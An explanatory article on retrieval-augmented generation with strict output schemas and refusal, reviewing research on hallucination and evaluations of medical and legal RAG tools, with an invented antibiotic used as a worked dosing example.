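# Retrieval-augmented generation with strict output schemas and refusal: design and known limits

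## How retrieval, output schemas and refusal work together

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a document collection for passages relevant to a question and gives them to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Where a wrong answer would be harmful, as in medicine or law, developers can restrict the collection to documents vetted in advance, such as official guidelines or case law. They can also impose an output schema, a machine-readable description of the fields an answer must contain and the values each may take. Finally, they can require a refusal, a statement that the documents do not support an answer, whenever the passages don't settle the question. Researchers also call this abstention.

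### Why language models state falsehoods fluently

A language model produces text one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. GPT-2, the small model used for the examples in *Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), has 50,257. At each step, the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary based on the text so far. The software then draws one token at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely, and appends it to the text. The process repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end.

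In this loop, the model uses only its parameters and consults no record of facts. The parameters are numbers that training has fitted to a large body of text so that likely continuations score high. A wrong date in the right format can score as well as the right one. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts in May 2025 gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

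Kalai and colleagues give a statistical explanation for false output. They consider a task in which the model's own probabilities are used to separate valid statements from random errors, in a set containing half of each. They prove that the model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on this task. (The exact bound subtracts two correction terms, which are small for facts like birthdays, where each right date has 364 wrong alternatives.) For a birthday that the training text never mentioned, the sorting is about as accurate as chance, with an error rate near one half, so nearly every date the model generates will be wrong. The result also implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

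Later training could teach a model to say "I don't know" when unsure. But most benchmarks give that response zero points, the same as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical one that abstains.

Retrieval puts the missing fact into the prompt, where the model can copy it. This removes much of the need to guess, but the model can still make errors. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, a model answered "2" or "3" in ten trials, although the word was in the prompt and has only one D. A model can also contradict a retrieved passage, even though the passage is in the prompt.

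### Origins of the design

Refusal has the longest history of the three parts. Until 2018, in most reading tests for software, the supplied paragraph always contained the answer, so a system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most like an answer. For *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) paid crowdworkers to write 53,775 questions that the paragraph did not answer, each with a plausible wrong answer in the text. One question asks for the name of a 1937 treaty on whaling. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, and the plausible wrong answer is the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940, which appears just after it.

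On a test set that mixed unanswerable questions with ordinary ones, the best system scored 66.3 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer. People scored 89.5, and a program that refused every question would have scored 48.9. About half of the wrong answers to unanswerable questions exactly matched the plausible but wrong answers that crowdworkers had marked. Those systems are long obsolete, but a refusal rule still has to handle text that is on the right subject and contains something of the type the question asks for without answering it.

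Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and trained a model to write answers from the few that a search returned. It got 44.5% of the questions in one standard set exactly right, against 36.6% for the best model without retrieval, which was many times larger. When no retrieved passage contained the answer, it was still right 11.8% of the time, drawing on what its parameters had stored. Lewis and colleagues counted this as an advantage over systems that can only copy. In a system that must answer from vetted documents, it is a flaw, because those answers have no source and the model was wrong 88.2% of the time when the passages lacked the answer.

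Schema enforcement dates from 2023, when Willard and Louf built Outlines, an open-source library for constrained decoding. At each step of generation, this method blocks every token that would break the schema. Commercial services added enforcement later. OpenAI's 2023 "JSON mode" (JSON is a common text format for data in named fields) did not guarantee that output would match a particular schema, and Willison recalls in his weblog note *OpenAI* (2024) that the output could fail to be JSON at all. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced schema enforcement in August 2024. On the company's test of complex schemas, its newest model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added. An early edition of Anthropic's *Structured outputs* lists the equivalent feature as a public beta, with a version label from November 2025.

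### From the documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, someone approves the documents and software splits them into passages, each with an identifier that an answer can cite. The splitting needs care because, for example, separating a dose from the sentence that limits it to adults leaves a passage that is misleading on its own.

The system then indexes the passages. For semantic search, a separate model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. The question also gets a vector, and the search ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it. Lewis and colleagues made the probability of passage *z* for question *x* proportional to exp(**d**(*z*) · **q**(*x*)), where **d**(*z*) is the passage's vector and **q**(*x*) is the question's. They kept only the *k* most probable passages, with *k* set to five or ten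 in training.

Such a ranking returns the closest passages even when none of them is relevant. If a user searches a collection of kidney guidelines for parking fines, the search still returns, say, the five closest passages, all about kidneys. Commercial products work the same way. According to Google Cloud's *Retrieval and generation output of RAG Engine*, each result consists of a passage, its source file and a score for similarity or distance. No field indicates whether the passage answers the question. A developer can discard everything beyond a certain distance, which removes the kidney passages in this example. This does little against a passage about the right drug but the wrong patient, because that passage is very close to the question.

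The system therefore needs a separate check for sufficient evidence, meaning passages that together contain what the answer requires. In *PAGE-RAG*, Chen, An and colleagues (2026) define this check as a function *s*(*q*, *E*) of the question *q* and the retrieved evidence *E*. The system answers if the function returns 1 and refuses if it returns 0. They worry that evidence that is "related yet insufficient" may lead the model to fill the gap from its parameters.

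The rule was tested on two books, *Simulacra and Simulation* and *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, with 182 questions that the books answer and 24 that they do not. With the rule, the system refused all 24 and answered 90.1% of the others correctly under lenient marking. Without it, accuracy rose to 95.1%, a gain of about nine right answers, but correct refusals fell to 4. A comparison based on accuracy alone would therefore favor the system without the rule, even though that system makes up answers when the books don't contain them. The sample is small, and both books are famous enough that they were probably in the model's training data, which may account for some of the gain in accuracy.

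If the evidence passes, the model generates its answer in the format the schema sets. In OpenAI's version, software first converts the schema into a grammar. After every token, it determines which tokens the grammar allows next and sets the probability of all others to zero. For example, an opening brace is allowed at the start of the output but not halfway through a field name. This restriction has side effects on accuracy. The order of the fields also matters, because the model writes from beginning to end. Weaviate's *Structured outputs*, part of the manual for a search product, puts a reasoning field before the answer so that the model writes its reasons first.

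Validation comes next, because schema enforcement is incomplete. According to the current edition of Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, the service cannot enforce a numeric range, may return a permitted value with different capitalization, and can stop in the middle of the object if the answer reaches the length limit. Google's *Structured outputs* offers minimum and maximum values but still tells developers to prepare for "schema-compliant but semantically incorrect outputs". These are wrong but valid outputs, which satisfy the schema but have false content.

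The system finally returns either an answer or a refusal. OpenAI's and Anthropic's interfaces already use the term "refusal" for cases where the model declines a request as dangerous, and the output may then ignore the schema altogether. A question about a dose that the documents happen to omit is safe, so it doesn't trigger this kind of refusal. For such questions, the developer has to add an escape value to the schema, which is a permitted entry such as null or "insufficient_evidence" that lets the model report that it found no answer.

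### The five fields

A schema for advice can include fields for a recommendation, a rationale, a confidence figure, the sources, and what would change the answer. Software can check something about each field.

| Field | What software can check | What it cannot check |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Present, of the right type, among the permitted values if there is a list | Whether it is correct |
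| Rationale | Present, within a length limit | Whether the conclusion follows, or whether the model reached it that way |
| Confidence | A number between 0 and 1 | Whether the figure is honest |
| Sources | Each identifier belongs to a passage that the search returned | Whether the passage supports the recommendation |
| What would change the answer | A list with at least one entry | Whether those facts would reverse the decision, and whether others would too |

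Of the output fields, readers are most likely to overrate the rationale, since a fluent paragraph looks like evidence of thought. Anthropic warns that a field asking for the model's step-by-step reasoning may trigger a safety refusal, and advises developers to ask for a short explanation instead.

A range check accepts a confidence of 0.9 whether or not answers marked 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A developer can measure that over many questions with known answers, but no program can determine it from a single output.

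Sources can be checked more fully than other parts of the output, but a schema that fixes only the form of a source identifier doesn't prevent wrong ones. In *Guided Decoding and Its Critical Role in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Uğur, Yılmaz and colleagues (2025) tested two open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.3-70B, on Turkish legal documents. They used three tools to enforce a set pattern for identifiers, such as "344.0321.DOR.2021_1630505603_page_623". Wrong identifiers still appeared, at rates from 0.06% to 3.2%. The highest rates came from Llama with no worked example in the prompt, and adding two examples brought its rate below 0.5% with every tool.

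A developer can close part of this gap by writing a new schema for each question, with the identifiers of the retrieved passages as the only permitted values. The model then cannot cite a passage it did not receive, though it can still cite the wrong one. Each new schema adds a delay the first time it is used, which OpenAI put in 2024 at up to ten seconds for a typical schema and up to a minute for a complex one. Developers cannot combine Anthropic's built-in citation feature with JSON output, because the service rejects the request. Weaviate shows an alternative that developers can build themselves, in which each sentence of the answer has its own list of source identifiers.

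The last field lists the pivotal conditions, the smallest set of facts that would reverse the decision if they changed.

### A dosing question, with and without the decisive passage

Orlavin is an invented antibiotic. A pharmacist asks what dose to give a 74-year-old woman with a urinary tract infection and a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min. Creatinine clearance is a measure of kidney function, and hers is poor. The search returns three passages from the approved prescribing guide:

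- ORL-12: "Adults with urinary tract infection: 500 mg every 12 hours for 7 days."
- ORL-15: "Creatinine clearance below 30 mL/min: 250 mg every 24 hours, duration unchanged. Do not use in patients on dialysis."
- ORL-31: "The kidneys remove about 80% of each dose. Blood levels rise as creatinine clearance falls."

The evidence is sufficient, and the model completes the object:

```json
{
  "rationale": "Creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min is below the limit of 30 in ORL-15, so the reduced dose applies. The duration comes from ORL-12.",
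  "recommendation": "250 mg every 24 hours for 7 days",
  "confidence": 0.93,
  "sources": ["ORL-12", "ORL-15"],
  "would_change_answer": [
    "Creatinine clearance of 30 mL/min or more: 500 mg every 12 hours",
    "Patient on dialysis: do not use orlavin"
  ]
}
```

The pharmacist can open two short passages and confirm the dose in under a minute. If the laboratory result is a month old, the final field shows why a new test is worthwhile.

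If ORL-15 had never entered the collection, or if the search had ranked it fourth, the system would still retrieve three passages: ORL-12, ORL-31 and a new one, ORL-40, "Measure creatinine clearance before treatment in patients over 65." All three concern orlavin and two concern the kidneys. A model could easily answer 500 mg every 12 hours for 7 days, citing ORL-12. That answer would pass every software check in the table, because its source exists and contains those figures, and the patient is an adult with a urinary tract infection. But she would receive 1,000 mg a day, four times the right amount. A model might also halve the dose based on ORL-31, which looks prudent but isn't supported by any passage.

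The system should return this:

```json
{
  "rationale": "ORL-12 gives a general adult dose. ORL-31 indicates that blood levels rise when kidney function is poor. No passage gives a dose for a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min.",
  "recommendation": "insufficient_evidence",
  "confidence": null,
  "sources": [],
  "would_change_answer": [
    "An approved passage with orlavin dosing for a creatinine clearance of 25 mL/min"
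  ]
}
```

Here the pharmacist can see from the final field what to look for elsewhere. Software can check that the fields are consistent, for instance that a refusal comes with no confidence figure, but it can't check whether the refusal was warranted. The same object would also have been valid in the earlier case, where the system had ORL-15. A system that returned it every time would never state a false dose, but its coverage, the share of questions it answers rather than refuses, would be zero.

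### Valid, grounded and true

A well-formed answer with a source can still be wrong, though people often treat it as correct. An output is valid if it satisfies the schema, which a program can determine. It is grounded if the supplied passages support it, which requires comparing the meaning of the output with that of the passages. It is true if it matches the facts, and the passages themselves may be wrong about those.

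An early demonstration of schema enforcement produced an output that was valid but wrong. Willard and Louf asked GPT-2 what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, the model gave a rambling answer that mentioned 1895 and a place near Paris. When its output was restricted to "19" followed by two digits, it returned 1952, which fits the pattern, but Chomsky was born in 1928. The answer was also ungrounded, because the model was given no passages. Lewis and colleagues, by contrast, reported correct answers without grounding, with 11.8% accuracy on questions where no retrieved passage contained the answer.

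Grounding can also be partial. In Google Cloud's sample output, the software links the generated statement that a rectangle is red to two supporting passages, with scores of 0.99 and 0.96. Another retrieved passage describes a blue rectangle, but the scores measure only support, so they do not reflect the conflict.

Weaviate's manual states, "Your schema controls the shape of the response, not the content," and its sample runs provide a more practical example, apparently by accident. Two of them use the same question to query a collection of contracts for the most recent one about AI. One returns a partnership agreement dated November 15, 2023. The other returns an agreement dated May 15, 2023, and adds that the later contracts do not concern AI. Both objects fit the schema. In another pair of runs, with a field for sources, the same two dates each come back with a source identifier, although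 at most one can be right.

An answer can be valid and fully grounded, with no conflict among the passages, and still be false. If a misprint in ORL-15 of the approved orlavin guide changed 250 mg to 2500 mg, the system would recommend ten times the correct dose and cite its source accurately. The evidence check would pass because the passage answers the question. Only the people who approve the documents can catch that error.

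## Limiting search to vetted medical sources: the neurology guideline test

Vetting can be as simple as listing the websites a search may use. In *Evaluating Web Retrieval–Assisted Large Language Models With and Without Whitelisting*, Masanneck, Epping and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such a list in neurology. They put 130 questions to three models from Perplexity, a company that sells AI-assisted web search. They compared searching the whole web with searching only aan.com, the site of the American Academy of Neurology (AAN), and neurology.org, which carries the academy's journals.

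The questions came from an earlier paper by the same group, Masanneck, Meuth and Pawlitzki (2025), *Evaluating base and retrieval augmented LLMs with document or online support*. The three neurologists picked five clinically relevant points from each of 13 recent AAN guidelines and wrote two questions per point, one asking for the fact and one describing a patient to whom it applies.

Two of the models, Sonar and Sonar-Pro, ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but Sonar-Pro could take in more text. The third, Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, ran on DeepSeek-R1. For comparison, the researchers added OpenEvidence, a service for health professionals that searches its own index of biomedical literature. Each system answered every question four times in March 2025, which gave 3,640 answers. Two neurologists graded the answers as correct, inaccurate or wrong without knowing which system had produced them, and a third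 settled disagreements.

| Model | Correct, whole web | Correct, two approved domains | Change in mean grade (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar | 60.4% | 78.1% | +0.23 |
| Sonar-Pro | 79.8% | 87.7% | +0.08 |
| Sonar-Reasoning-Pro | 81.2% | 89.0% | +0.08 |

OpenEvidence scored 82.5%. Limiting search to vetted medical sources brought the weakest model almost level with Sonar-Pro searching the open web. This required only a change to a search setting, with no new training.

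### Which answers improved

The last column of the table shows that the restriction clearly reduced wrong answers only for Sonar. Sonar gave wrong answers 11.7% of the time on the open web, and the restriction removed about a third of them. A correct answer earned 2 points, an inaccurate one 1 and a wrong one 0. If *c*, *i* and *w* are the shares of each, the mean grade is 2*c* + *i*, which equals 1 + *c* − *w* because the shares add up to one. For Sonar-Pro, *c* and the mean grade both rose by about 0.08, so *w* hardly changed. The same holds for Sonar-Reasoning-Pro, and Masanneck and colleagues describe the rate of wrong answers in these two models as "almost unaffected".

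So in the stronger models, the net gain came from the middle grade, which covered answers that were incomplete or had a small error that could mislead. That gain is useful, but vetting documents did little in those models to prevent potentially harmful advice, which was graded "wrong".

To see how much the sources mattered, one investigator labeled every cited page as professional (journals, official guidelines, medical societies) or nonprofessional (news sites, blogs, general health portals). The researchers then used odds ratios to relate these labels to the grades. An odds ratio of 0.50 halves the odds of a higher grade, for example from 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) to 2 to 1 (67%). For Sonar, the odds ratio was 0.50 for citing at least one nonprofessional page and 2.18 for citing an AAN page or journal. For Sonar-Pro, only AAN citations had a significant link to grades, with an odds ratio of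 6.85. Sonar-Reasoning-Pro showed no significant link.

These ratios are associations, so they don't show that the type of source caused a poor answer. An oddly worded question might be hard to answer and also lead the search to a blog. The comparison between open and restricted search is better evidence, because the same models answered the same questions on the same day. Its results don't fully agree with the ratios, since Sonar-Reasoning-Pro gained eight points from the restriction even though its grades showed no significant dependence on the kind of source it cited.

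### The questions came from the approved sites

All 130 questions derive from AAN guidelines, and the restricted search includes the AAN's own sites, so the models could search the source of the answers. The researchers acknowledge that this may have contributed to the gain, but give reasons to think it wasn't the main cause. They had partly paraphrased the guidelines when writing the questions, no model came close to a perfect score, and OpenEvidence did about as well with a much broader collection.

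OpenEvidence scored 82.5%, close to what the two stronger Perplexity models scored on the open web and five to six points below what they scored with the restriction. This is what one would expect if the gain came from searching the two right sites rather than from excluding bad ones. However, OpenEvidence discloses little about its technology, so the comparison can't settle the question. Masanneck and colleagues propose a better test that keeps the AAN questions but restricts the search to European neurology guidelines. The approved collection would then be authoritative without being the source of the correct answers.

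Even that test would omit the most important case for a system that has to refuse, because no question in the set concerns something the approved documents do not cover. A hospital's collection will have many such gaps, and restricting the search makes them more common by excluding other pages that might have held the answer. The model may then answer anyway, as in the orlavin example. The grading would probably have penalized a refusal in any case, because "wrong" included answers that failed to address the question.

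Some medical tests include questions that a system should decline. *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Large Language Models for Postoperative Decision Support* (2026) describes a set of 150 queries, of which 30 have nothing to do with care after surgery, and credits a model for declining those 30. But a model can recognize them by subject alone. A question about wound care that the documents don't answer would be a harder test.

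### From memory to a guideline: the German benchmark

The neurology test compares two kinds of search, whereas *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues, 2026) compares a model given an approved document with the same model answering from memory. The document was the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity. It belongs to the country's highest class of guidelines, S3, which requires a systematic search of the evidence and a formal consensus. Five models answered 50 questions based on the guideline, with and without the search's five highest-ranked passages.

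Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, graded the answers without being told which ones had used the guideline. It scored accuracy from 1 to 5 and flagged "content-level hallucination", meaning any claim that contradicted the reference answer or established knowledge, or any invented specifics.

| Model | Answers with hallucination, from memory | With guideline passages | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
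| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26% | 2% | +0.36 (not significant) |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 36% | 4% | +0.94 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64% | 4% | +0.86 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58% | 6% | +0.72 |
| GPT-5-chat | 28% | 4% | +0.30 (not significant) |
| All five | 42% | 4% | +0.64 |

As in neurology, accuracy rose most in the weaker models. This may partly be because DeepSeek and GPT-5 already scored above 4 out of 5 without help, which left them little room to improve on the scale. Hallucination fell sharply in every model. The rate also dropped from 32% to 1% on 25 new questions from the same guideline, and from 40% to 4% on 20 questions from a second German guideline.

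False content fell sharply here, while wrong answers hardly changed for the two stronger neurology models, most likely because the models had different starting points. The Perplexity models could already read the web, whereas these models began with only their parameters. In an earlier study, Masanneck and colleagues found that giving GPT-4o documents to draw on raised correct answers from 60% to 87% and cut wrong ones from 12% to 4%. Having a relevant document seems to prevent most outright errors, and choosing better documents then mostly improves precision. This reading is tentative because the studies used different models and grading.

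The 42% deserves some caution too. Three surgeons also graded the answers after software had removed the citations, but they could still tell which answers had used the guideline 98.5% of the time. Their expectations might have influenced their grades, so Vollmer and colleagues rely more on the automated judge. But they checked the judge against the same surgeons, and they note that it may share the bias. In an earlier round, the surgeons had flagged hallucination in only 1.3% of Mistral's answers from memory and in 7.3% of answers from a GPT-5 system that had the guideline. Vollmer and colleagues consider that count narrower and not comparable with the later one. In the later round, the surgeons and the judge flagged hallucination at similar rates, in 16.5% and 18.2% of all the answers they both graded.

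The remaining errors came partly from the search, which included the right section among its five passages for 92% of questions. When the researchers skipped the search and gave the correct section to DeepSeek, the only model they tested this way, its hallucination rate was zero and its accuracy was 4.96.

### When retrieval lowers accuracy

A dental study found no such benefit. Some heart patients need antibiotics before dental work to prevent infective endocarditis, a life-threatening infection of the heart. Rewthamrongsris, Thongchotchat and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Large Language Models for Infective Endocarditis Prophylaxis*, wrote 28 true-or-false questions on the American Heart Association's 2021 guideline and supplied models with passages from it. They compared three of the models' scores with the scores they had published earlier for the same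 models without retrieval. GPT-4o stayed at 78.6%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell to 62.9% and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 69.3%.

Neither decline was statistically significant. When the prompt began with "You are an experienced dentist", Gemini did slightly better with retrieval than without, while Claude still did worse. These results are weak evidence that retrieval harms a model, but they show that an approved guideline can fail to help.

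Rewthamrongsris and colleagues suggest several reasons. The guideline is well known and was probably in the training data, so the passages gave the models little new information. Its most important content, such as which patients need antibiotics and which drugs to give, is in tables, which can be hard to find with a plain-text search. Questions about a case also often use different words from the guideline, so the search returns the wrong passages. The researchers did not test any of these explanations.

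Their scoring may also have contributed. They counted refusals and expressions of uncertainty as incorrect, so a model that received an unhelpful passage and said so was marked wrong. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which they tested only with retrieval, scored 42.1% without the dentist prompt, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A model that often declined to commit to an answer could easily score that low, but so could one that consistently misread the passages.

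A single accuracy figure also treats all errors alike. In *Re*, a letter to the journal about the study, Mourão and Juliasse (2026) point out that withholding antibiotics from a patient with an artificial heart valve is far more dangerous than giving them to someone who doesn't need them.

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) provides larger and more detailed evidence. Eighteen medical experts examined the passages a typical system retrieved from a mixed medical collection for 200 questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. Only 21.8% of the top 16 passages were relevant, and for 31% of the questions none were. When GPT-4o used these passages, the share of its answers that the experts rated factual fell from 68% to 62%.

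The experts had also listed the facts that a good answer to each question must contain. When the search missed one of these facts, the small model Llama-3.1-8B included it 46.7% of the time without retrieval and 39.4% with retrieval. Poor passages seem to make the model omit facts it would otherwise have mentioned. A system restricted to its documents should leave such facts out, but the reader needs to know that something is missing.

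Kim and colleagues then improved the search by rewriting each question and filtering out irrelevant passages. On exam questions, all nine models they tested did better with this method than with ordinary retrieval, but the two strongest did no better than they had without retrieval.

Current models may have even less to gain in plain knowledge. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), which uses Chinese-language materials, reports that ten models scored 0.975 to 0.997 out of 1 on guideline knowledge but only 0.182 to 0.447 on real-world laboratory scenarios. In those scenarios, they were fairly good at picking out the relevant facts about the patient (0.770 on average) but poor at matching them to evidence (0.165) or making a recommendation (0.160). The neurology test shows a milder form of this gap, because every Perplexity model did better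 on factual questions than on cases, with or without the restriction. Finding the right guideline doesn't close the gap, because someone still has to work out which sentence applies to the patient.

Even when a model already knows the guideline, an approved document still gives the clinician a passage to open and check. Vollmer and colleagues expect this benefit to outlast any gain in accuracy. It depends on the citation being correct, which is a separate problem.

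### Longer conversations

All of these tests used single questions, but a clinician may ask a dozen in a row. In *RAG in clinical practice*, Jung, Cho and colleagues (2026) built a system on one approved document, the European Society of Cardiology's 2024 guideline on chronic coronary disease, and used gpt-5-mini to write the answers. They tested it with one two-part question about drugs to prevent blood clots after coronary bypass surgery. They asked it 100 times with no earlier conversation, and 100 times after each of five conversation histories, which contained 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 questions and answers on related subjects. They then used GPT-5 to check whether the retrieved passages supported each answer.

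With no prior exchanges, 5% of the answers contained unsupported claims. The figure was 40% after ten exchanges and stayed between 37% and 44% up to fifty.

The main cause appears to have been the search, which used the earlier conversation as well as the new question. With no history, it found the sentence recommending lifelong aspirin after bypass surgery. After ten exchanges, it returned a passage about patients who had received stents rather than bypass surgery and also needed anticoagulants. One answer from this condition graded the use of two antiplatelet drugs after bypass surgery as "Class IIb, Level B", a conditional recommendation. The guideline excerpts given to the model contain no such grade for that treatment. The model may have copied it from the stent passage, which has the same grade next to advice for patients with atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder.

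The 40% is a rate of ungrounded answers, some of which may have been true. It comes from one question and one system, so it is weak evidence of how often other systems fail. But the documents were the same in every trial, and vetting them more carefully would not have helped. A working check for sufficient evidence would have helped, because a passage about stents doesn't answer a question about bypass surgery.

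Jung and colleagues recommend searching with the latest question alone. This fixes the drift but causes problems with follow-ups such as "And if she is on dialysis?", which are unclear without the earlier turns. A developer can have a model rewrite each follow-up as a complete question before the search, though the model may introduce errors.

Few evaluations would catch a fault like this. *Evaluation Methods for Inference-Time Retrieval-Augmented and Graph Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 157 studies of retrieval systems in health care. Of these, 89.2% tested the system only offline, away from clinical work, and just 29.9% evaluated the search separately from the answers.

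## Commercial legal research tools: the Stanford audit and what followed

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters have long dominated legal research in the United States. Between October 2023 and January 2024, they released three chatbots that answer questions from their own databases: Lexis+ AI, AI-Assisted Research in Westlaw (Thomson Reuters's main research service), and Ask Practical Law AI. Ask Practical Law AI searches only practice guides written by Thomson Reuters's lawyers, while the other two also search court decisions and statutes.

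Both companies advertised retrieval as a cure for hallucination. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters said it avoided hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) at Stanford and Yale collected these statements and noted that neither company had published evidence for them. They then tested all three products.

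### The test

The researchers wrote or adapted 202 questions and registered them publicly on 22 March 2024, before running them, so that they could not later pick the ones that made the tools look bad. (They had already tried one, on abortion law.) The questions fell into four groups:

- 80 general research questions, such as bar exam problems or "What are the four fair use factors?"
- 70 questions whose answer depends on the court or the date, for instance where federal appeals courts disagree or a recent ruling changed the law
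- 22 questions with a false premise, including a request for a case showing that a pedestrian who absorbs sunlight can be charged with stealing it from nearby solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

For comparison, the Stanford researchers put the same questions to an April 2024 version of GPT-4 without retrieval, telling it to cite case law and avoid hedging. They ran Westlaw's tool in late May and the others in March and April. Legally trained graders scored every answer by hand. Another grader, who had only the written instructions, rescored 48 of the answers and agreed with the first label 85.4% of the time.

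### Correctness and grounding

The graders scored each answer for correctness. Any false statement made an answer incorrect, even one that didn't matter to the question. They also scored correct answers for grounding, meaning whether the citations supported the main claims.

Magesh and colleagues illustrate the labels with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. "Yes" with a citation to *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, is correct and grounded, so they call it accurate. "Yes" with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, is correct but misgrounded. "Yes" with no citation is ungrounded, and they class it as incomplete, as they do refusals. They count an answer as hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

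This definition is broader than the everyday sense of hallucination, an invented case. The researchers defend it by pointing out that a tool could link to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question and still have "hallucination-free" citations in LexisNexis's sense, because the case exists. Lawyers cite cases to show a court that the law is as they claim, and a real case that says something else can't show that. Such a citation is also harder to detect than an invented one, because a database search will find the case.

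Their definition of grounding is also stricter than the usual one in computer science. The source must both support the answer and be valid law for the question, so an answer that accurately repeats an overruled case is misgrounded. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) goes further and proposes judging each legal claim by whether its source justifies it for the particular court, date and stage of proceedings.

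### Results in spring 2024

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 63% | 17% | 46% |
| GPT-4, no retrieval | 49% | 8% | 43% | 47% |

All three products hallucinated less often than GPT-4, but none came near zero. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI had the same rate, 17%, for very different reasons. Lexis+ AI answered most questions accurately. Ask Practical Law AI gave an incomplete answer to nearly two-thirds of them, and when it did give a complete one, it was wrong or misgrounded almost as often as GPT-4. A buyer who compared only the hallucination rates would have thought the two equally good. (Coverage can't be worked out exactly from these figures, because "incomplete" mixes refusals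 with correct answers that lacked a citation.)

Retrieval helped with the 30 simple factual questions, on which GPT-4 hallucinated 17 times, Westlaw five times and Lexis+ AI once. Much of that improvement came from incomplete answers, which Westlaw gave to 23 of these questions and Lexis+ AI to 14. A lawyer who asks who wrote an opinion is much better off getting no answer than the wrong judge's name.

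On 20 questions about well-established rules, the pattern reversed for Westlaw. It hallucinated on nine of them, compared with one for GPT-4 and none for Lexis+ AI, although Westlaw's tool appears to have been built on GPT-4. The groups are too small for firm conclusions, but the result resembles Kim and colleagues' finding in medicine that retrieved passages made some answers worse. The length of Westlaw's answers probably contributed too, because a single false statement was enough to mark an answer as hallucinated. Its answers averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

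### Four causes of error

The products listed the documents they retrieved, so the researchers could compare these with the answers and look for the likely cause of each hallucination. Some hallucinations had more than one likely cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
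| The source did not apply (wrong court, wrong statute, overruled) | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misreasoned | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted a false premise | 6% | 0% | 3% |

The researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge. It offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real order from a federal court in Virginia. The search probably retrieved the order because the plaintiff's name was William Luther and the text, about 900 words long, contains the word "judge" nine times, which put its vector close to that of the question. The model then presented the order as Wilgarten's, and its next sentence implied that a Judge Ellis had written it. The real author was Judge Brinkema. The link in the answer worked, so the citation met LexisNexis's advertised standard. A check for sufficient evidence should have stopped the answer, since nothing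 in the order connects it to Wilgarten.

Before the main test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI about abortion restrictions. It answered with the "undue burden" standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court overruled in 2022 in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*. The answer cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overruled and which LexisNexis's own citation checker marked as sound. *Reynolds* merely describes *Casey*, and the model took the old standard from that description. Software that checks the status of each cited case will miss this error, because the answer cited *Reynolds* rather than *Casey*.

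Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake in the main test, but in its case the search had found the right information and the model misinterpreted it. All three articles cited in the answer covered the reversal, and one had the words "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title.

Westlaw's main problem was misreading its sources. One answer cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the proposition that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has got back part of the money. The Court had held the opposite. Another answer reported that a court had recognized players' intellectual property in the online world *Second Life*, but the cited passage only describes an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game.

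These errors point to a difficulty with vetting legal documents. Even a court opinion approved for the collection contains sentences that don't state the law. It includes the losing side's arguments, the facts, and often a description of a lower court's ruling that the court goes on to reverse. Once software has split the opinion into passages, the sentence that rejects an argument may be in a different passage from the argument itself.

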